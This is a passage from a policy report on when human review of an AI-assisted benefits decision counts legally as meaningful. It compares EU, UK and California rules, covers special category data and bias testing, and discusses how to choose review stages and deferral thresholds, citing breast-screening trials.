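The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

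California's test resembles the ICO's list. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer treats as the main reason for a refusal, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025. As a result, the test is narrower than the one in SCHUFA. If a trained loan officer reviews a score along with the applicant's other papers and has the power to depart from it, the technology falls outside the rules, even if the score usually determines the decision.

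Where the rules apply, a business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it affected them, and usually let them opt out. The business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules apply only to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits agency.

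### The warehouse worker's claim under each set of rules

The same model can fall under different rules depending on how the agency uses it. The table compares a summary that a caseworker checks against the file before deciding, a proposed refusal that a caseworker signs, and a refusal that the system sends automatically. For California, the example is a private health-care company that uses a similar tool to decide on a patient's treatment.

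| Rules | Summary | Proposed refusal | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Outside | Depends on how far the caseworker relies on the proposal | Covered, and lawful only under an exception |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Outside | Outside if the caseworker's part is meaningful | Covered, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act | High-risk unless an exemption applies | High-risk | High-risk |
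| California | Outside | Outside if the reviewer meets the three conditions | Covered |

The proposed refusal is the difficult case under the data protection rules. The northern reviewer reads the evidence first and makes her own decision, while the southern reviewer only approves a list. Under the ICO's draft, only the northern reviewer would count as having taken part in the decision, even though both agencies use the same model and its output is worded identically. A court that followed SCHUFA would probably reach the same conclusion.

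A model that only writes summaries can also, in effect, make the decision. This happens when caseworkers have time to read only the summary and it leads them to one outcome every time. A regulator would then probably pay more attention to how caseworkers spend their time than to whether the document is called a summary.

AI agents make it harder to tell whether a person took part in a decision. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence on agents by 20 November 2026, to inform its code of practice. One concern is that an agent may retrieve information and update other systems without approval at each step. If the agency's agent disregards an old hospital letter at step six, a caseworker who signs at step twenty may not know there was a decision to make about the letter.

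### Do these tests reward a nominal reviewer?

An organisation can reduce its legal duties by adding a person to the decision, which gives it a reason to keep that person's involvement to a minimum. A caseworker who glances at each of the day's forty proposals for thirty seconds spends twenty minutes on them in total. If the law accepted this as involvement, the agency would no longer owe claimants the explanation and human review required for automated decisions. Ben Green warns that human oversight can make a doubtful system look respectable, and a legal test this lenient would have the same effect.

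In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to earlier deactivations of Uber drivers, and found that human involvement in them was hardly more than symbolic. The ICO's criteria and its request for records are also meant to prevent token review. The AI Act removes the incentive for it, because a provider gains nothing by adding a reviewer to a high-risk system.

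These answers deal well with the southern reviewer's button but are less convincing for a reviewer who does only part of the job. A caseworker may have good training, full authority and access to the file, but only two minutes per claim and never enough time to open it. On paper, she meets most of the ICO's criteria. She fails to take the relevant data into account, but an outsider could discover this only from the agency's logs, and the ICO sets no minimum review time.

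Enforcement also depends on someone noticing that no person took part in the decision. Uber's drivers could see that an app had shut them out, and 171 of them complained. The warehouse worker receives a letter with a caseworker's name at the bottom, so she has little reason to suspect that the caseworker never opened her file.

The tests for meaningful involvement describe what a reviewer must know, consider and be able to do, but none requires evidence that she catches mistakes. The Italian and German professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues studied made every choice themselves but still took on the bias of the system that advised them. The law could count such people as fully involved. Requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of mistakes would be difficult, because regulators would need a reliable measure for every kind of decision. Regulators could at least ask organisations to share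 any tests they have run.

The agency would have less to gain from a nominal reviewer if it gave every claimant the same protections, whether a person or the software made the decision. The ICO recommends something similar where an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect significantly. Every refusal would list the documents considered, name the person who read them and explain how to ask for a review. If the agency refuses 3,000 claims a year and 12 per cent of those claimants ask, reviewing 360 files at 45 minutes each takes 270 hours, or about eight weeks of one caseworker's time. The agency might still want a nominal reviewer where the law forbids an automatic decision outright, which is more likely when the file contains medical records.

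## What changes when the decision uses special category data?

An organisation can use special category data only if an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR applies. Even then, stricter rules govern automatic decisions based on it. The benefits agency can't avoid these rules, because it has to read about a disability to assess it.

### What Article 9 protects

Article 9 of both the EU and UK GDPR covers data that reveals a person's race or ethnic background, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a particular person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

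The ICO's *What is special category data?* explains that using such data is more likely to interfere with fundamental rights, such as freedom of religion or association, or to expose someone to discrimination. For example, a warehouse manager who knew which workers belonged to a union could stop giving them shifts. Privacy alone doesn't determine what counts as special category data, which includes a broken leg but not a bank balance, even though many people would rather reveal the broken leg.

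Health data includes more than diagnoses. According to the ICO, one appointment with a family doctor doesn't reveal anything about a person's health, but a list of appointments at an osteopath's clinic may. Nearly every page of the warehouse worker's file is therefore health data, including an invoice for physiotherapy.

### Facts that nobody entered

A system can also create special category data by inference, such as by guessing a claimant's ethnicity from her surname. In Britain, the ICO treats inferred data as special category data if the organisation intends to draw a conclusion about one of the categories, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. The agency can store surnames without having to meet Article 9's conditions. If it used them to sort claimants by likely ethnicity, it would be processing special category data even when its guesses were wrong.

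The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could work out someone's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counted as processing special category data. Its reasoning didn't depend on whether the commission wanted anyone to draw that conclusion.

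The judges decided that data "concerning" health or sex life does not need a more direct link than data "revealing" beliefs, even though Article 9 words the two differently. They relied partly on the GDPR's own definition of health data, which uses the word "reveal".

The case was about publication on the internet, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies to an agency's internal files. Read literally, it could cover almost any list of surnames. The ICO's test avoids that result but suits language models less well. Kearney and colleagues found that signs of identity in a person's writing changed models' answers, although nobody had asked the models to infer anything. An agency using such a model may therefore treat claimants differently without intending to infer anything about them. The ICO tells organisations to consider fairness even where they draw no inference, but that duty is looser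 than those in Article 9.

### Why checking the result comes too late

Suppose the hospital sends the warehouse worker's entire record, including letters about a pregnancy she ended twelve years ago, and the model's summary includes a sentence about them. A caseworker deletes the sentence and correctly awards the benefit. The caseworker still knows about the pregnancy, and the software supplier may have a copy in its logs.

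In C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU noted that processing sensitive data can itself be a particularly serious interference with private life. The harm is smaller if the model reads the letters but leaves them out of the summary. But a thief could still find the copy, and the letters could influence the model's proposal without appearing in it.

The ICO's *Special category data* tells organisations to settle and document their Article 9 condition, the legal ground for using the data, before they start using it. According to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, an organisation with no condition and no valid consent can't use the data, however good its reasons. It has to change its plans, and the ICO can't give it special permission.

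Someone who reviews finished proposals can therefore correct a wrong refusal but can't undo a needless disclosure. Preventing one requires a person to act before the model opens the file.

### Which records does the model need?

The ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?* describes a condition in British law that suits the agency, because it applies to social security, including disability benefits. To rely on it, the agency must identify the legal right or duty involved, keep a policy document, and hold no more data than it needs. Consent would be a weaker basis, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse.

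Which data is necessary depends on the person. In one of the ICO's examples, a coach company can justify random drug tests for its drivers but not for staff whose jobs don't affect safety. Similarly, a psychiatric report may be essential to one disability claim and irrelevant to another.

| Record | Does the claim need it? | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's letter and report on a spinal scan | Yes, they show what she can do | Give them to the model |
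| Letters about the pregnancy | No | Ask the hospital not to send them |
| Counselling notes | Only if her mental health or its treatment adds to her disability | Hold them back until a caseworker has checked |
| Union representative's letter about lifting at work | Perhaps, but it reveals that she is a union member | Keep the description of the lifting and remove the union's name |
| Name and address | Not for weighing the evidence | Replace them with a case number |

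The agency can protect irrelevant records most reliably by not collecting them. It could ask the hospital for letters and test results about the worker's spine instead of the complete file. If tailoring each request takes three minutes, 10,000 requests a year would take 500 hours, or about 71 working days for one person.

However, a narrow request can miss evidence. If the hospital filed the surgeon's letter under "pain clinic", a clerk there might not send it. The agency could show the claimant the list of records it plans to request and let her add to it, since she knows which clinicians she has seen.

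Someone must also decide whether an outside company's model may receive the file. Replacing the worker's name with a number lowers the risk, but the file remains personal data while the company works on the agency's behalf. It may not be personal data for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying her. The Council of the EU wants to clarify this in a new Article 25a of the GDPR. But medical files are hard to anonymise. Her colleagues might easily recognise a warehouse worker from a small town who had a rare spinal operation in March.

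Before the agency sends anything, its data protection officer should find out whether the supplier keeps the text, trains models on it or lets supplier staff read it. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the agency can run a model on its own computers or keep the medical records out of the system.

An AI agent needs tighter limits because it can search for data on its own. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions and least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. The agency could let its agent open only this worker's file, and require a caseworker's approval before the agent requests psychiatric records.

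EU lawmakers are considering a new exception for sensitive data in AI systems. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes it as covering data that developers can't feasibly remove, and the Society for Computers & Law reports that the member states want to add safeguards. The exception would probably do little for an agency that deliberately gives a model medical records, because the agency could choose not to send them.

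### When a nominal reviewer makes a decision unlawful

Under Article 22(4) of the EU's GDPR, an organisation can't base a solely automated decision on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of that data or a law permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction applies even if a contract, a law or the person's consent would otherwise permit the automated decision. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place.

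The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* relaxed Britain's general rule on automated decisions but kept a prohibition for special category data. This prohibition, in Article 22B, applies even if a decision is based only partly on such data.

The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) lists three conditions that lift the prohibition: explicit consent, a contract, and a decision required or authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or the law must also meet one of 23 substantial public interest conditions.

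The benefits agency would find it difficult to rely on consent, partly because claimants need the money. On the Act's wording, the decision must also be based entirely on data whose use the claimant has explicitly agreed to, so using one employer's record without her agreement would rule out consent as a basis. A disability benefit doesn't normally involve a contract that the agency could rely on instead.

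That leaves authorisation by law, which the ICO interprets generously. The law doesn't have to mention automation. A general legal power can be enough if the organisation can show why automating the decision is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose. The agency would have to explain why a caseworker working from the model's summary wouldn't be sufficient.

An automatic decision would also need a different Article 9 condition. The social security condition, which allows caseworkers to use the medical file, isn't one of the 23. The file could therefore be lawful evidence for a caseworker's decision but not for an automatic one.

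This makes a nominal reviewer much riskier. Suppose the agency also issues bus passes based on age. If a court found that nobody was meaningfully involved in those decisions, the agency would have to give applicants an explanation and offer them human review, but it could still automate the decisions. With disability claims, the same finding could make every decision unlawful unless one of the conditions applied. If the southern reviewer's daily list doesn't count as involvement, all 10,000 decisions in a year could be unlawful, including correct awards. Offering appeals afterwards wouldn't make them lawful.

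The ICO also warns that a small amount of special category data is enough for the rule to apply. In its example, a financial company looks for fraud by comparing bank accounts, social media and other sources. At that scale it comes across some health data incidentally, and it needs a condition for processing it. A housing office might have the same problem if one application in fifty included a hospital letter. It could refer those applications to a caseworker, provided the software recognised the letters.

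The ICO's interpretation comes from its March 2026 draft. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Two people for one face

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, no one may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems recognise people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database.

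The benefits agency might install a camera that compared visitors' faces with photographs of people banned for threatening staff. If the agency had a legal basis for using the camera, two people would have to confirm a match before a guard turned anyone away. The rule doesn't cover a system that only checks whether a claimant is who she says she is.

How much the second verifier adds depends on how independent her judgement is from the first's. Suppose the camera wrongly matches 100 innocent visitors in a year, and each verifier confirms 10 per cent of these mistakes. If their errors are independent, both will confirm about one of the 100. If the second always agrees with the first, both will confirm ten. If they look at the same blurred picture and the second repeats half of the first's errors, both will confirm five.

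The agency should therefore hide the first verifier's answer from the second, and give her a different picture if it has one. Even with these precautions, adding a second check means rejecting more correct matches. If each verifier independently rejects 5 per cent of them, requiring both to confirm a match raises the loss to nearly 10 per cent.

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An officer at a border post may have no colleague available. But a mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so anyone claiming an exception should have to show more than inconvenience.

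### Who may read the whole file?

When a caseworker checks the model against the full file, one more person learns about the warehouse worker's past. Blacking out parts of the file would protect her privacy but could hide the evidence. If the surgeon also mentions on page 61 that she has been depressed since the operation, a program that removes every page mentioning mental health will remove the evidence about sitting too.

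Redacting heavily to protect the claimant's privacy also creates a legal risk. A caseworker who can't consider the evidence may not count as meaningfully involved, and the result could then be an unlawful automated decision.

At a minimum, the reviewer should be able to see everything the model received. If a page is too private for a caseworker who is bound by confidentiality, the agency should ask why it gave the page to the model. Hiding names and places of birth is easier to justify, because they might bias the reviewer and rarely help to show how long someone can sit.

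The agency can limit access in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the caseworker sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access | The full file, but only for claims assigned to her | She still sees irrelevant history |
| Staged disclosure | The relevant records and a list of the others, which she can open if she gives a reason | She may not open the page that matters |
| Specialist reviewer | The relevant records and a nurse's or doctor's answer about the rest | She has to trust the specialist |

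Role-based access should come first because it doesn't weaken the review. If sixty employees can open every file but only four decide claims, the agency can remove access for the other fifty-six without withholding anything from the people who need it. The ICO, in an example about care homes, accepts that staff directly involved in a resident's care may view confidential information to support that care. A caseworker has a comparable reason to read the claims she decides, but no such reason to read her neighbour's claim.

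Staged disclosure protects more of the claimant's history, but how well it works depends on how the agency describes the withheld records. "Letter from HIV clinic" reveals the sensitive information, while "hospital letter, two pages, 2019" gives the caseworker little reason to open it. If opening a record requires a manager's approval, the caseworker will probably open fewer on a busy day. Requiring her to type a short reason, and logging access automatically, would discourage idle curiosity without slowing her down much.

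A specialist can answer a narrow question, such as whether anything in the withheld pages affects how long the worker can sit. A nurse may also notice that a drug causes drowsiness, which a caseworker could miss even with the full file. If one claim in ten takes twenty minutes of a nurse's time, the agency needs about 333 nurse hours a year. But if the nurse overlooks something, the caseworker is in much the same position as with a faulty AI summary. The agency could keep this arrangement for the most sensitive records and have a second nurse reread a sample.

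### Testing for bias means collecting more data

The agency may need to record claimants' ethnicity to find out whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, even though it doesn't need that information for any single decision. Leaving ethnicity out doesn't prevent bias, as Obermeyer and colleagues found with the American hospital score. Age and sex aren't Article 9 categories, so the agency can test for differences between those groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

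The EU's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to find and correct bias. In 2026, the EU added Article 4a, which keeps that permission and extends it to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to other AI systems. The extension applies if bias is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

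Lawmakers disagreed about how easily organisations should be able to use special category data. According to Mondaq, the extension was a key concern of the EU's data protection authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators restored a requirement of strict necessity.

*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets six conditions for using special category data to correct bias. The organisation may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task. It must limit re-use and apply strong security, including pseudonymisation. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must also explain why it needed the data.

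The agency should therefore start by changing names in invented or anonymised claims. But that test can't reveal every problem. If people from one community live far from a clinic and have fewer medical letters, the model may refuse their claims more often, whatever name is used. The agency can find this only by comparing real outcomes.

Such a comparison needs many people. Suppose the model proposes refusing 30 per cent of claimants overall but 36 per cent of one minority. Among 400 people from that minority, this means 144 refusals instead of 120, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance. Among 50 people, it means 18 instead of 15, which could easily be chance. Strict necessity can't sensibly mean using so few records that the test is useless.

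Few people need to see the sensitive details. An analyst can compare outcomes by ethnicity without seeing names or medical letters, and caseworkers don't need to know anyone's ethnicity. If the analyst finds a gap, an experienced caseworker can read a sample of the 144 refused files to look for the cause. The agency should avoid publishing figures for very small groups, because a table showing three claimants of one faith in one town could identify them.

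The ban on access by other parties makes independent audits harder. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a contractor working for the agency counts as another party. A cautious agency could let an outside auditor design the test and inspect the code and totals, while its own staff handle the data. The auditor would then have to trust that the staff had used the right records.

Deleting the ethnicity data makes the test harder to repeat. The agency can keep anonymous totals to show that it closed the gap. But if it wants to check again after the supplier updates the model, it may have to ask claimants for their ethnicity a second time.

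## How should the stage and the cases for review be chosen?

The benefits agency can't have a person carefully review every stage of every claim. It has to choose which stages a person should review, and then which claims should get most of that person's time.

### Six questions about a mistake

It makes more sense to start with the mistakes the agency fears than with the staff budget, and to ask six questions about each mistake in the order shown here. A manager who starts with the budget may well end up with a quick check just before the letter goes out, because a reviewer is easiest to add there. The two examples are the surgeon's letter on page 61 that never reached the model, and the instruction that gave the limit for sitting as ten minutes instead of thirty.

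| Question | Page 61 is missing | The limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the error arise? | When software loads the file | When the policy team writes the instruction |
| At which stage can a person see it? | Right after loading, from the page count; later, only by opening the file | Before launch, by comparing the text with the regulations; later, mainly across many refusals |
| When does harm begin? | When the refusal goes out | When the first wrong refusal goes out |
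| Can the agency reverse it? | Partly, with back payment | Partly, but for hundreds of people |
| How much time is there? | A day or two, since a claim can wait | Weeks, if someone checks before launch |
| How many cases can people review properly? | All of them, if the check is a page count | All of them, because there is only one text |
| Stages chosen | While the model works, and again before the letter | Before the model runs, with an audit later |

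Managers who look only at finished letters can easily get the first answer wrong. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy written at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a common design in which one part of a system finds documents and another writes an answer from them. Testers who look only at the answer can't tell which part failed. If the agency's managers read the warehouse worker's refusal letter and decided that the model reasons badly, they might buy a better model, but the new model wouldn't receive page 61 either.

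A check can prevent harm only if it happens before the harm begins. To prevent a needless disclosure of medical records, for example, the check has to happen before the model runs. If the agency can fully reverse a mistake, it can wait to find it afterwards, but otherwise at least one check has to come before the harm begins.

Delay can also harm claimants. Someone who can't pay this week's rent gains little from a perfect decision next month. The agency could pay her provisionally and review the claim afterwards, because stopping a payment is easier than getting her flat back if she loses it.

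The number of cases comes last because it shouldn't determine how much harm is acceptable. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, takes a similar view in a non-binding guide to human oversight. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, because mistakes may affect people's rights in ways that are hard to undo. An agency with too few reviewers can hire more, accept a queue or use the model for fewer decisions. Halving the time reviewers spend on each claim would keep the number of reviews the same but may make most of them useless.

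Review at one stage is enough if the check catches nearly every instance of the mistake, or if the mistakes it misses are easy to correct. Otherwise the agency needs a second check that is likely to miss different things. A page count can't reveal a letter that the hospital never sent, but a caseworker who telephones the claimant might hear about it. A second person reading the same summary would help much less.

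### When is a review worth its cost?

Even if the agency has decided that a caseworker should look at claims before the letters go out, it may want to reserve full reviews for the claims where they are likely to help. Chow's rule, published in 1970, is the classic method for choosing them. It lets a system decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and the system should decline whenever answering has a higher expected penalty.

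*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for decisions with two possible answers. If declining to answer is a fiftieth as bad as making a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 98 per cent sure of "yes" or "no", and hand over all other cases for human review.

But the person who takes over can also be wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decider is always right. Learning to defer, which researchers began to develop in 2018, takes the person's mistakes into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that learning to defer reduces to the older problem if asking the expert always costs the same. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues,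 2026) shows that the best rule for a model that is already trained is to hand a case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking.

The agency can work this out with four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the model's proposal is wrong in a particular claim, and *L* the cost of a wrong decision. A review costs *r*, and the decision is still wrong after the review with probability *h*. Adopting the proposal has an expected cost of *pL*. Referring the claim to a caseworker costs *r* for certain, plus an expected *hL* for her mistakes. Referral is cheaper when

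*pL* > *r* + *hL*

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *r*/*L* + *h*

If a review costs £40, a mistake costs £2,000 and the reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 7 per cent (40/2,000 + 0.05). For a claim with a 10 per cent chance of error, adopting the proposal without review costs £200 on average. Reviewing it costs £140 on average, including £100 for the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer relies on the model's output and is wrong 12 per cent of the time, reviewing costs £280, so adopting the proposal without review is cheaper.

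| Cost of review | Reviewer wrong | Refer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | Never (Chow's rule) | 2% |
| £40 | 5% | 7% |
| £20 | 5% | 6% |
| £40 | 12% | 14% |
| £10 | 12% | 12.5% |

The reviewer's accuracy matters more than the cost of the review. Halving the cost of a good review lowers the threshold by only one percentage point. A hasty £10 review that is wrong 12 per cent of the time is worth paying for on fewer claims than a careful £40 one. The 14 per cent threshold is a reason to have caseworkers read the evidence before they see the proposal, if that keeps their error rate nearer to 5 per cent, but not a good reason to let software settle more claims.

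A single figure for *h* is a simplification, because a reviewer who relies on the model makes most of her mistakes on cases the model also gets wrong. If she catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct proposals, the threshold becomes (*r*/*L* + *w*)/(*c* + *w*). The threshold is 6.5 per cent for the agency's better reviewers, who catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of correct proposals. It rises to 12.5 per cent for reviewers who catch only 30 per cent of errors, if they wrongly overturn the same share.

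Reviewers' reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast images. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper presents a system that uses an expert's recent results to estimate the expert's current reliability. The system beat methods that assume a constant error rate, though only with simulated experts. At the agency, it would send fewer claims to a tired caseworker, though giving her a break would be simpler.

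Both rules also give the whole decision to either the model or the person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the machine has one fact about each case and the human has another. Neither can work out the answer alone, so even a perfect choice between their two answers often fails. The agency's model may have found a scan result on page 12, while the caseworker has heard about an operation by phone. A referral should therefore give her the model's list of evidence, with page numbers, as well as the file.

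### Where the threshold misleads

The agency doesn't know *p*. It has only the model's confidence score, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate with deep neural networks, the technology behind language models. If the model gives a 3 per cent chance of error to claims that are wrong 12 per cent of the time, a 7 per cent threshold will leave all of them unreviewed. The score only has to put each claim on the correct side of the threshold, since a claim marked 20 per cent gets the same treatment as one marked 30.

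A score that works in testing can fail in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers first tested on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. When they ran it live at 12 sites, the new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. The benefits agency should expect a similar problem when it changes its claim form or a hospital adopts a new kind of letter.

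One reason to settle the stage of review before choosing the cases is that a model can be highly confident in a mistake, as it may be with the wrong limit for sitting. No referral threshold, however sensitive, will catch such a mistake, but a check before launch deals with it.

The formula also treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose the agency values a wrongful refusal at £10,000, because it can leave someone without an income, and a wrongful award at £2,000. If a caseworker reviews a proposed refusal, she can only leave it in place or turn it into an award, so any mistake she adds is of the cheaper kind. With the better reviewers, reviewing a proposed refusal pays when

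0.6 × *p* × £10,000 > £40 + 0.02 × (1 − *p*) × £2,000

This is true for any *p* above about 1.3 per cent. For a proposed award, the two amounts are swapped, because her mistakes can take money from people who qualify. Review is then worthwhile only if *p* is above about 17 per cent. So if a wrongful refusal is counted as five times as bad as a wrongful award, nearly every proposed refusal is worth reviewing, but most proposed awards are not.

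Nobody can measure whether £10,000 is the right figure, and some reasons for review can't be included in the calculation. A claimant may reasonably feel that a person should have read her medical history before the agency turned her away, even if that would not have changed the decision. The agency should treat this kind of reason as a fixed rule, such as "no refusal without a caseworker", and use the threshold only for choices the rule leaves open.

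Staff may also not have time to review every claim above the threshold. If 3,000 claims are above it and staff can properly review only 2,000, the agency can start with those where a review is likely to save the most. But by the agency's own figures, each of the other 1,000 reviews would also save more than it costs, which is a strong argument for hiring another caseworker.

### One radiologist or two

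The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden tested routing, in which a score decides how much human attention a case gets. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk.

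*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45 per cent fewer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a measured fall in workload of 44.2 per cent.

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
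| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because a programme could find more harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it did. Some summaries report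 a 12 per cent reduction, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it non-significant.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Lund University, where part of the research team works, says the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may have helped radiologists find more cancers. Sánchez adds that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and collected no data on ethnicity. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, concludes that each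 new screening programme has to validate such a system locally.

MASAI shows the benefits agency that varying the depth of review by score can save nearly half the reading without a large increase in missed cases. The agency can test this fairly before relying on it, as MASAI did, by assigning cases at random to the old and new arrangements and following both groups.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. Screening found cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women, whereas the agency refuses about 300 of every 1,000 claims. The researchers could count many of the missed cancers because women who have one often return with symptoms, but a claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses may just give up. A suspicious mammogram also leads to more tests before any treatment, while a refusal takes effect at once.

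Above all, a radiologist read every image in MASAI. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), is closer to an agency that leaves some claims unread. It compared standard reading with an AI-based method on the same 31,301 women's images. Under the AI-based method, nobody read the images that the software classed as low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The radiologists' workload was 63.6 per cent lower, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls for further tests also rose by 14.8 per cent, and the researchers couldn't show that the recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one.

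Every woman in the Spanish trial also had a standard double reading, so none depended on the software alone, and the researchers could see which cancers the radiologists found in images the software had cleared. An agency that stops reading its low-risk claims has no such comparison unless it creates one.

### Claims that the score didn't select

If the agency refers only claims with high risk scores, it learns nothing about the others. Even if the referred claims reveal many mistakes, just as many could be passing through unread, so a manager can't tell from the referred claims alone how well the score finds mistakes. Mou and colleagues' system has a related gap, because it gets feedback on the expert only from the cases it hands over.

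The model can also become less accurate on the unread claims without anyone noticing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, explains that a model's accuracy can fall as its data changes while ordinary technical measures, such as memory use, stay normal. The review also found that relatively few studies had tested monitoring and audit methods in realistic use, so the agency can't assume that a commercial dashboard will detect the problem.

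An agency can estimate how many errors the score misses by reviewing a random sample of the cases it did not select. Suppose the score selects 2,000 of 10,000 claims for full review. The agency also picks one in twenty of the other 8,000 at random, and a caseworker reads each of these 400 files in full. At 45 minutes each, this takes 300 hours, or about 43 working days. If she finds eight wrong decisions, the error rate among the 8,000 unselected claims is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, or roughly 80 to 310 mistakes. Even if she finds none, there could still be about 60 mistakes among those claims.

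Software should select the sample of claims, because a manager who picks files by hand may avoid the long ones. The sampled claims should go into the same queue as the referred ones without a label, because caseworkers may skim claims they know were sampled. As in a blind re-decision, the caseworkers should work from the regulations, not the model's instruction.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could cause a real mistake. Random sampling avoids this risk because it uses only genuine claims. It can also be used to test the score. If the score is accurate, about 3 per cent of the claims marked with a 3 per cent chance of error should turn out to be wrong.

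In law, though, a spot check counts as human involvement only for the claims that someone checked. Routing can therefore leave thousands of solely automated decisions, and each one that uses medical files must meet a specific legal condition. An agency that can't meet such a condition can follow the Swedish trial but not the Spanish one. It can use the score to decide whether a claim gets 15 minutes or 45, but a caseworker has to decide every claim.

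### The agency's full arrangement

Before the model handles any claims, a lawyer compares its instruction with the regulations, the policy team tests it on closed claims with altered names, and the data protection officer decides which records the model may receive. These checks apply to all four kinds of output.

| Output | Stage | Reviewer's role | Claims reviewed | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
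| Summary | After the records load, and before the decision | Checks that the file is complete, then reads the evidence and decides | All | She corrects the summary before deciding |
| Recommendation | Before the letter goes out | Forms her own view from the evidence, then adopts or overrides | All: refusals in full, awards for 15 or 45 minutes depending on the score, and a random sample of the shorter reviews again in full | Override before the letter; afterwards, an appeal heard on the original file, with back payment |
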